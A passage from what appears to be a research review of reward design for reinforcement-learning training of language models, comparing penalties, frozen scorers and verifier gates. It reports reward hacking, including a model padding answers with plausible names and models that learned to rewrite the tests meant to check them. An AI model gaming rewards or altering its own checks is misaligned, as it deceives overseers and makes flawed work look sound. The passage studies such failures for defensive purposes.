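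Wu and Tang tested the strength and form of their one-sided penalty but did not compare it with a two-sided one. GRPO subtracts the group mean from each reward, which partly undoes the protection the one-sided penalty provides.

Freezing the scorer's weights prevents the score from changing while the text stays the same. RLCSD does this, but again the main ablations don't test it. Freezing doesn't help with the other exploits and could make one of them worse, because the policy may move towards text that the frozen scorer never learned to judge.

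The best evidence supports using an outside verifier. Pan and colleagues tested four design choices in RLCSD, and letting the verifier set the sign of each update mattered most. They explain that the difference can have the wrong sign even after the contrast has removed much of the effect of style.

*LongTraceRL* (2026) tested a similar rule with a different kind of reward. It trains models to answer questions about long texts and gives an extra reward for meeting a rubric only if the final answer is correct. When wrong answers could also earn the extra reward, the average test score fell from 59.0 to 57.1, and the model increasingly listed names from the text that looked relevant. The fall in test scores is better evidence of harm than the combined reward, which was higher without the restriction, partly because more rollouts could earn the extra reward.

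It's less clear that the verifier has to act as a gate. Tan and colleagues compared multiplying CTRL-RAG's reward by a correctness check with adding the two. Average accuracy was 83.1% with multiplication and 82.9% with addition. On the faithfulness test PRGB, multiplication scored 79.3% and addition 80.0%.

A verifier can also miss problems it doesn't check for, such as padding or a drift in style in a solution whose final answer is correct. Wu and Tang's models learned to rewrite the tests meant to check them. Usually no program can decide the sign for harmlessness or tone, so a designer has to rely on people or another model's judgement.
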